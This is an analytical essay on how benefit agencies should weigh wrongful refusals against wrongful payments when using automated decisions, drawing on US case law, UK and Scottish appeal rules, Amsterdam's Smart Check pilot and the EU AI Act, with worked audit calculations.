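A government should be careful about setting targets for the success rate of appeals. If 100 people appeal and 60 win, making appeals easier might raise those numbers to 300 and 120. The success rate would drop from 60% to 40% while the number of corrected errors doubled. To lower the rate, an agency could also concede every strong case just before the hearing, which helps those claimants but hides the errors from anyone who looks only at hearings.

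### Who bears the risk during a dispute

While a dispute lasts, either the claimant goes without the money or the government pays someone who may not be entitled to it. American constitutional law has allocated this risk differently depending on the benefit.

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how New York City ended welfare payments. The city sent recipients a letter with its reasons and gave them seven days to ask a senior official to review the case, but only in writing. If the official agreed with the caseworker, payments stopped at once. Recipients could then have a full hearing and would receive the missed payments if they won. State rules required a hearing within 10 working days and a decision within another 12, but the government admitted it did not meet these limits.

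The Court ruled that the hearing had to come before the payments stopped. A wrongful termination could deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits", and the search for food and rent would also make it harder to fight the decision. Recipients had to be able to speak in person, question witnesses and bring a lawyer if they could get one. An impartial official then had to give reasons for the decision. The Court accepted that the government would probably never recover what it paid to ineligible people in the meantime, because they would have nothing to repay it with.

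Justice Hugo Black objected that the government would have to keep paying money it did not owe, even to people who had committed fraud. He also predicted that the ruling would hurt the poor. His prediction has some merit, because an agency that cannot easily stop payments has a reason to be slower to start them. The protection would then help existing recipients but make new applicants wait longer.

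#### The three factors in *Mathews v. Eldridge*

Six years later, the Court declined to extend the same protection to disability insurance, which covers workers who become unable to work. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a man named Eldridge had lost his benefit after a review of his medical records, and argued that he should have had a hearing first. The Court weighed three factors:

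- how much the person stands to lose
- the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how far an extra safeguard would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard

On each factor, the Court found a weaker case for a prior hearing than in *Goldberg*. Disability insurance did not depend on financial need, so a recipient might have savings or a working spouse, and could apply for welfare if necessary. The decision was usually based on doctors' reports, which are easier to assess on paper than a welfare recipient's honesty. Eldridge could also read a summary of the evidence and reply before his payments stopped. Finally, nearly everyone would ask for a hearing if payments continued until it took place, and the cost "may in the end come out of the pockets of the deserving".

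The argument about need is the least convincing. The government admitted that a full challenge took more than a year. According to figures cited in the case, disabled workers' families in 1965 had a median income of $2,836 a year and median savings of $940, enough to replace about four months of income.

The two sides also argued about the reversal rate. Officials reversed 58.6% of the decisions that people appealed after a reconsideration, but only 12.2% of all denials. About three-quarters of those reversals came at the reconsideration stage, which took a median of two months. Without them, the rate was 3.3%.

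The Court was right that a two-month loss matters less than a longer one, but by the same reasoning the 3.3% should count for more. If these rates applied to 1,000 terminations, 89 people would wait two months for a reversal and 33 would wait at least a year. The 89 would lose 178 months of payments between them, and the 33 would lose at least 396, more than two-thirds of the total.

Even so, the figures offer some support for the ruling. If the other 878 people were all ineligible and kept their payments for a year by asking for a hearing, the government would make 10,536 months of wrongful payments to prevent 574 months of wrongful exclusion. That is worthwhile only if k is above 18 for each month. If half of them did not challenge the decision, the threshold would fall to about 9. It would fall further if some of the 878 were eligible but had given up.

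### Paying during a challenge

When people in Scotland challenge a cut to a disability benefit, Short-term Assistance pays them the difference between the old award and the new one from the day they ask for a new decision. It covers disability payments for children, working-age adults and pensioners, according to the Scottish Commission on Social Security's *Literature Review*. The Child Poverty Action Group's *Jam today* explains that people have to claim it separately at each stage, for example by ticking a box on a form. The government deducts the assistance from the arrears if they win, but lets them keep it if they lose.

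This can be compared with two other rules. Suppose 1,000 people challenge a decision to stop a benefit of $100 a month, each case takes eight months, and 600 people win:

| Rule during the challenge | The 600 who win | The 400 who lose |
|---|---|---|
| Stop paying, then pay arrears | Each wait up to eight months for $800 | Receive nothing |
| Keep paying, then reclaim from those who lose | Have no gap in payments | Each owe $800 |
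| Keep paying and never reclaim | Have no gap in payments | Keep $320,000 between them |

Back pay reduces the harm of a delay but does not remove it. The Scottish rule is worthwhile here if making an entitled person wait a month for $100 does at least two-thirds as much harm as wrongly paying someone $100. If only 12% of challengers won, the wait would have to do more than seven times as much harm as the wrong payment.

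Reclaiming the money from people who lose their appeal puts them in debt when they have just lost an income. Many will be unable to pay, so the government may recover little. The prospect of debt can also deter people who are entitled to the benefit. Someone with a 60% chance of winning must accept a 40% chance of owing $800, so a cautious family may turn down the payments or not appeal at all.

The main objection to the Scottish rule is that an ineligible person can gain $800 by bringing a hopeless challenge. If another 1,000 ineligible people did so, the cost would rise from $320,000 to $1.12 million and the queue would get longer. A faster process would reduce both the cost and the incentive to bring such challenges. If cases took two months, a losing challenge would be worth only $200. Continued payment also gives the government a financial reason to decide quickly, whereas stopping payment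 before the decision lets it keep, interest-free, money it will later owe to people who win.

Short-term Assistance is only available to people who already had an award, according to mygov.scot, so it doesn't help new applicants. In the DWP's figures for England and Wales, about 70% of PIP reconsideration requests concerned initial decisions, mostly on new claims. Most of those people would have had to wait without the benefit even under the Scottish rule.

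British law outside Scotland provides less financial support while claimants challenge a decision. According to JUSTICE, in 2021 Employment and Support Allowance, for people too ill to work, was the only DWP benefit that continued during an appeal, and Universal Credit was replacing it. Claimants did not receive these payments during the reconsideration they had to go through before appealing. In 2020, the High Court held that requiring this step without payment was an unjustified obstacle to these claimants' access to a court under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

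With health insurance, back payment may come too late to help. Beverly Likens, a disabled woman in Kentucky, was in hospital with severe anaemia on the day her Medicaid ended, days before an operation to treat constant bleeding. KFF Health News' *Lost in the Mix of Medicaid ‘Unwinding’* reports that losing coverage put the operation at risk. An insurer can pay a bill later, but that only helps if the hospital was willing to treat the patient.

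### Reasons that people can answer

People can correct an error only if they know what it is. Before Eldridge lost his benefit, the agency told him by letter why it thought he had recovered, so he could reply that he had arthritis of the spine rather than a strained back. If the agency had written only "you no longer meet the medical criteria," he would have had nothing specific to dispute.

Many automated notices are flawed. KFF Health News' *Medicaid ‘Unwinding’ Decried as Biased Against Disabled People* reports that Colorado's state auditor found problems in 90% of the Medicaid notices it sampled in 2023. Not all of these problems would prevent an appeal. However, *Medicaid for Millions in America Hinges on Deloitte-Run Systems Plagued by Errors* (Pradhan and Liss, 2024) reports that state systems also sent paperwork to the wrong addresses, and a person who never receives a notice may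 miss the deadline to challenge the decision.

A useful notice gives the fact that decided the case, where the agency got that fact, and the rule the agency applied. For example, it might list the $2,100 in March wages that the agency counted, the name of the employer, and the $1,800 limit. Someone who left that job in February can see the mistake immediately. Software can easily print these details, since it must have used them to reach the decision.

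### Whether human reviewers catch mistakes

A right to human review does little to correct wrong decisions if reviewers usually repeat the original mistake, as investigators in Michigan often did with the fraud findings from MiDAS.

The outcome of a review can depend heavily on whether the reviewer seeks new evidence, because a reviewer who reads only the original file cannot find facts missing from it. PIP reconsiderations are an example, although people, not software, make PIP decisions. In 2019, the DWP began contacting claimants during reconsiderations, where appropriate, to ask for more evidence. The share of reconsiderations that changed the award rose from 23% in January to 39% in December. The department links the increase to the new approach, but the change was not randomised and the pandemic soon disrupted the figures.

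Asking for more evidence may also save money. *The cost of not getting Personal Independent Payment decisions right* (2024) estimates that the DWP spent £23 million to £29 million on cases from 2019/20 in which a tribunal overturned its decision. There were 59,400 such cases, so the DWP spent about £390 to £490 on each, excluding the tribunal's own costs. Even a long phone call to ask for evidence should cost much less.

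An agency can test how well its reviewers catch wrongful refusals. It could have specialists thoroughly investigate a few hundred automated refusals, then give the same files to ordinary reviewers without telling them which refusals were wrong. It could show the software's decision to only half the reviewers to measure how much it influences them. If the reviewers who see the decision miss many more errors than the others, the agency should ask staff to record their own judgement before seeing it.

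### When the software is at fault

A successful appeal normally corrects one case. If a software fault caused the mistake, the fault may have affected many other people and will keep doing so until someone fixes it. *Errors in Deloitte-Run Medicaid Systems Can Cost Millions* (Liss and Pradhan, 2024) reports that the Medicaid systems run by the consultancy Deloitte can take years to repair. Pradhan and colleagues add that changes required by the 2025 law are now straining these complex state systems further.

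Suppose a fault wrongly refuses 50 people a month and takes a year to fix. If the agency waits for appeals and one in ten people wins, it will correct 60 of the 600 refusals. The agency would do much better if it treated the first successful appeal as a warning, stopped using the faulty rule, and reopened every case the rule decided. If the first person refused wins after two weeks, the fault will have affected about 25 people by then, compared with about 400 if the appeal takes eight months.

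## Writing the specification down and testing it

An agency should record its error ratio, cut-offs, ceilings and deadlines in one document before a system goes live, with the reasons for them and the name of whoever approved them. If many refusals later turn out to be wrong, anyone can check whether the agency broke its rules or the rules themselves were bad.

### A worked specification

Suppose a benefit pays $200 a month for a year to households with a monthly income below $1,000. The agency gets 100,000 applications a year, and its past investigations suggest that 60,000 come from entitled households. Software checks each applicant's identity and documents, estimates the household's income and looks for signs of fraud. The specification might look like this:

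| | Identity check | Missing document | Income estimate | Fraud flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference standard | Identity confirmed in person | Full investigation | Income below the legal limit, after a full investigation | Full investigation |
| Error ratio (k) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Cut-off | Refuse if the chance of entitlement is below 17% after two methods fail | Close once repeated failed contacts bring the chance of entitlement below 17% | Refuse if the chance of entitlement is below 17% | Stop payment if at least 83% sure the person is not entitled |
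| Ceiling on wrongful exclusion, overall | 0.5% | 1% | 3% | 0.5% |
| Ceiling in any group | 1% | 2% | 5% | 1% |
| Default when information is missing | Pay for a month and verify in person | Use existing records, or pay while staff make contact | Interview the applicant by phone | Keep paying |
| Deadline for correcting a mistake | 7 days | 10 days | 30 days | 14 days |
| Result that suspends the system | More than 5% of in-person checks are late | Replies wait more than 10 days for someone to read them | 110 wrong refusals in a yearly audit of 1,825, or 16 in a monthly sample of 152 | Fewer than 83% of the first 200 flags prove right |

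The 17% and 83% come from the earlier cut-off formula with k = 5. A real agency would use a higher k wherever mistakes take longer to correct.

The ceilings are shares of all entitled applicants. Together they allow the agency to wrongly exclude up to 5% of them, or 3,000 people a year, and up to 9% of any one group, such as disabled applicants or people with irregular wages. The group limits are higher because some cases are harder to assess. People in those groups should have a say in this concession.

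The document also has to state what happens when the system is suspended. Here, the software could still approve applications, but only a person could refuse one or stop a payment. If staff could not reach a case within 30 days, the agency would pay the applicant provisionally. Without a rule like this, switching off a faulty system could leave applicants waiting.

### How many refusals to audit

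Suppose the income estimate leads to 30,000 refusals a year and about 5% of them are wrong. To estimate that share to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, the agency needs a random sample of

1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 1,825 refusals

At five hours per case, the audit would take about six full-time staff. Halving the margin of error to half a point would require four times as many cases, about 7,300.

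If 5% of the 30,000 refusals are wrong, the agency has refused 1,500 entitled people, or 2.5% of all entitled applicants. The 3% ceiling allows 1,800 wrongful refusals, or 6% of all refusals, so the specification requires the agency to suspend the system if auditors find at least 110 errors among the 1,825 refusals they check. If the true error rate is 5%, the audit has only about a 2.5% chance of triggering a suspension by bad luck. If the rate is 7%, that chance rises to about 95%.

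A year is a long time to wait for this result, so auditors should spread the work over 12 monthly samples of about 152. With a true error rate of 5%, a monthly sample would contain 16 or more wrong refusals by chance only about once in 20 years. If a fault tripled the error rate to 15%, a single month's sample would reach that threshold about 95% of the time.

A sample large enough for the whole programme may be too small for a group within it. If disabled applicants receive 3,000 of the refusals, the yearly audit will include only about 183 of those, and the margin of error for that group will be about three points. Reducing it to two points would take about 456 cases, so auditors should draw about 270 more from this group and adjust the overall estimate to allow for the extra cases. The audit would still miss people who never applied, so the agency would also need a household survey.

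### Testing other values of k

Reasonable people could disagree with a k of 5. The agency should therefore work out which decisions would change if k were 2 or 10, which means paying when the chance of entitlement is at least 33% or 9%:

| Group | Share entitled | k = 2 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62,000 applicants with low estimated incomes | 91% | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| 8,000 applicants close to the limit | 25% | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
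| 10,000 applicants somewhat above it | 10% | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |
| 20,000 applicants well above it | 2.5% | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| People who fail two identity methods | 40% | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| People with a missing document | 50% | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| People with a fraud flag that a second source confirms | 10% | Stop | Stop | Pay |

Nobody needs to settle the value of k to decide what to do about failed identity checks or missing documents. The income estimate also leads to the same decision for 82,000 of the 100,000 applicants. For the other 18,000, the choice matters a great deal:

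| k | Entitled applicants refused | Ineligible applicants paid | Yearly cost of paying them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,500 (5.8%) | 5,500 | $13.2 million |
| 5 | 1,500 (2.5%) | 11,500 | $27.6 million |
| 10 | 500 (0.8%) | 20,500 | $49.2 million |

A k of 2 would break the 3% ceiling, so the agency could not use that cut-off even if it preferred the lower ratio.

When the result depends this heavily on k, the best response is often to find out more about the people affected. Suppose staff phone all 18,000 and reach the wrong conclusion about one in ten of those who are entitled and one in ten of those who are not. They would refuse 300 of the 3,000 entitled people in this group and pay 1,500 of the 15,000 others. Across all applicants, the agency would refuse 800 entitled people and pay 7,000 who were not entitled. Both figures are lower than with the original rule and a k of 5. Before the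 cost of the calls, phoning does less harm than the best automatic rule at all three values of k, so people who disagree about k could still agree to make the calls.

If the calls cost too much, officials should ask why they disagree about k. They may disagree because they don't know how long wrongful refusals last, which they can measure. If they agree on the facts but still want different ratios, someone with the authority to decide should choose one after seeing how many people each option affects.

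### Who should set the ratio

Legislators are the obvious choice to write the specification, because they answer to voters for both taxes and hardship. But most voters may not claim the benefit, and a legislature cannot revise a law every time an agency buys new software. The agency knows its own data best, though its managers may prefer errors that nobody notices. Claimants know what a refusal does to a family, but the wider public bears most of the cost of wrongful payments and may not understand what claimants want.

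*Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) reports three online experiments with 3,249 people in the US and the UK that tested how well welfare claimants and non-claimants understand each other. Participants considered AI systems that decided claims faster than public servants but wrongly rejected more of them.

| | US, representative sample | UK, Universal Credit | US, choice between two AI systems |
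|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 987 (20% claimants) | 1,462 (48% claimants) | 800 (50% claimants) |
| Usual waiting time | 8 weeks | 4 weeks | 40 working days |
| Extra wrongful rejections accepted for a faster decision | 2.4 percentage points per week saved | 5 percentage points per week saved | A 0.2% rise in wrongful rejections per 1% of time saved |

In the first two experiments, participants rated each option from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). Claimants' ratings averaged about six points lower than non-claimants'. In the third experiment, claimants gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did, but the two groups differed much less in how they weighted accuracy.

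Non-claimants also overestimated how favourably claimants would rate AI, by 6.4 points in the US and 4.2 in the UK, even though UK participants earned a small bonus for each accurate guess. British claimants' guesses about non-claimants were off by only 0.9 points, which could be chance, but American claimants' guesses were off by 4.8. British non-claimants who had claimed other benefits before, or who knew a claimant, did not guess detectably better.

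These differences are modest, and a government that wanted a single number from the public could get very different ones by changing the wording of the question. In the UK experiment, participants accepted five more wrongful rejections per 100 claims to save a week, which implies that one wrongful rejection is about as bad as making 20 people wait another week. The figure from the first US experiment is about 42 people. In the third, participants were told that public servants wrongly rejected 30% of claims, so a 0.2% rise adds only 0.06 percentage points. On that basis, one wrongful rejection is as bad as making roughly 130 people wait another week.

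None of the experiments covered wrongful payments, so they cannot provide a value for k. They give a reason to ask claimants directly how much a refusal harms them instead of relying on what other people imagine. Legislators could then set a range for k and the ceilings, since they must decide how much public money to spend on preventing that harm. The agency would choose cut-offs within the range and publish the results.

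### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam consulted claimants about Smart Check, its welfare fraud model, and went ahead despite their objections. The city began designing the model in 2019 to choose which applications to investigate. More than half of the city's investigations of applications were finding no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of cases and save €2.4 million a year.

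It presented the plan to its Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people that included benefit recipients. The council persuaded the developers to remove age and some other variables. But in March 2022 it called for the project to end, arguing that using the algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

The first version of the model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones. Developers changed the weights in the training data, and the gap nearly disappeared. Before the pilot ended, the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry described the model as better than staff at choosing cases to investigate, and fairer on almost all sensitive characteristics.

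Openresearch.amsterdam lists the pilot's goals as detecting unlawful applications more effectively, wrongly flagging a smaller proportion of people, reducing bias and making decisions easier to explain. In 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations increased, but the chance that one would find a problem barely changed. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. The city stopped the pilot in November 2023, after spending an estimated €500,000 on development and €35,000 on consultants.

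People still disagree about what the pilot showed. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's final evaluation found that the model seemed to work better than the old method and wrongly flagged fewer people, but could not determine whether the model discriminated. The listed goals specify which way each result should move but not by how much, so they could not settle the disagreement.

The pilot may also have been too small to settle the question. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 15% of women and 12.3% of men, making the rate for women 22% higher. With 800 of each, a difference that size could easily be due to chance. The city would have needed about 2,500 women and 2,500 men to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A specification should include this calculation, because an agency that runs too small a pilot may be unable to tell whether a difference is real.

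The cut-off was a simpler problem. Lighthouse Reports thinks 0.56 was too low, partly because more than half of the cases in the training data deserved investigation, while staff had flagged only about 7% of real applicants. The city could have raised the cut-off, but that might not have removed the new bias.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, considers the whole idea wrong because he thinks officials should not use data about past behaviour to judge what people will do. He also argued that correcting bias for one group could leave it in place for another, such as migrant women. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about one more year to improve the model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, points out that the city went back to caseworkers whose decisions, by its own analysis, were biased against women and Dutch applicants.

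Berkers has a strong point. The pilot gave the city good reason not to use this version of the model, but no evidence that its caseworkers were fair. An agency should hold its staff to the same ceilings as its software and measure both before the pilot. Otherwise it may reject flawed software and return to caseworkers whose decisions are worse.

### Lopsided errors as a reason for disclosure

Amsterdam was unusually open and gave reporters several versions of the model. For less open agencies, *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) proposes a legal trigger. Its premise is that an agency acts for the public but has its own interests. For example, an agency may work harder to prevent wrongful payments than wrongful refusals because its overseers are more likely to notice the payments.

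Under the proposal, anyone who uses an algorithm for important decisions would have to publish its error profile, meaning the rates of wrongful approval and wrongful refusal, overall and for each group. If one kind of error is much more common than the other, or the pattern differs between groups, the law would presume that something may be wrong. The agency would have to justify the imbalance, and if it could not, it would have to disclose more about how the system works.

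An imbalance between wrongful refusals and wrongful payments can be justified. Cofone and Strandburg give the example of food stamps, where refusing a family in need almost certainly does more harm than paying a family that doesn't need the help. If an accurate test would be too difficult or expensive, a less accurate one should make more wrongful payments than wrongful refusals. An agency whose food stamp system did the opposite would need to explain why.

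A written error ratio would help an agency answer, but regulators should be careful when comparing it with the results. Cofone and Strandburg wrongly suggest that in criminal trials, if convicting an innocent person is ten times worse than freeing a guilty one, the errors should also be in a ratio of about ten to one. The invented benefit has a k of 5, but its income estimate produces 11,500 wrongful payments and 1,500 wrongful refusals, or nearly eight to one. The ratio k determines whether to pay the next group of applicants, while the totals also depend on how many people are easy to classify. A regulator should therefore check the cut-off and the cases close to it.

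Agencies often object that disclosure would help people cheat. Cofone and Strandburg reply that people can't learn how to cheat from error rates alone. More detailed disclosure could help them, but the risk depends on the system. A very accurate test is usually hard to cheat, because the easiest way to pass is to qualify. A very inaccurate test rejects so many entitled people that those who adapt to it may just be correcting its mistakes. The concern is most plausible for moderately accurate systems, and for those the agency could give the sensitive details only to an auditor or a court. An agency's claim that it needs secrecy to prevent cheating is less convincing if it already makes many wrongful payments.

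Companies that sell these systems also claim trade secrecy, which can encourage investment in better software. But publishing a product's error rates does not show competitors how to build it, and there is little reason to protect a poor product. Cofone and Strandburg would let auditors inspect a good product while limiting what competitors can see.

An agency may also say it doesn't know its error rates. Cofone and Strandburg consider this a warning sign in itself, and suggest that policymakers might ban a system until someone has measured its error rates. This seems reasonable for a benefit system, since a random audit of refusals would provide the missing figure.

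### What the law requires

Under the EU's AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if public authorities use it to decide who qualifies for essential benefits, or to reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Developers will have to test such a system against measures and thresholds they set in advance, and tell the authorities that use it how accurate it is. Before first using the system, a public authority will have to assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights.

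These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. The amendment also widens the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, which could help agencies check their group ceilings.

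The Act does not require a developer to count wrongful refusals separately, so one might try to comply by reporting only overall accuracy. The Act also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so it would probably not cover income averaging like Robodebt's.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, revised in June 2025, covers simple rule-based software. It applies to systems that federal departments have developed or bought since April 2020. Before launching a system, a department must complete and publish an impact assessment, which places the system at one of four levels. The department must also test for bias, monitor the results, explain decisions and tell people how to challenge them. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision.

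A benefit agency could comply with either set of rules without choosing an error ratio. But both require some kind of impact assessment, where the agency could record k, the ceilings and the audit plan.
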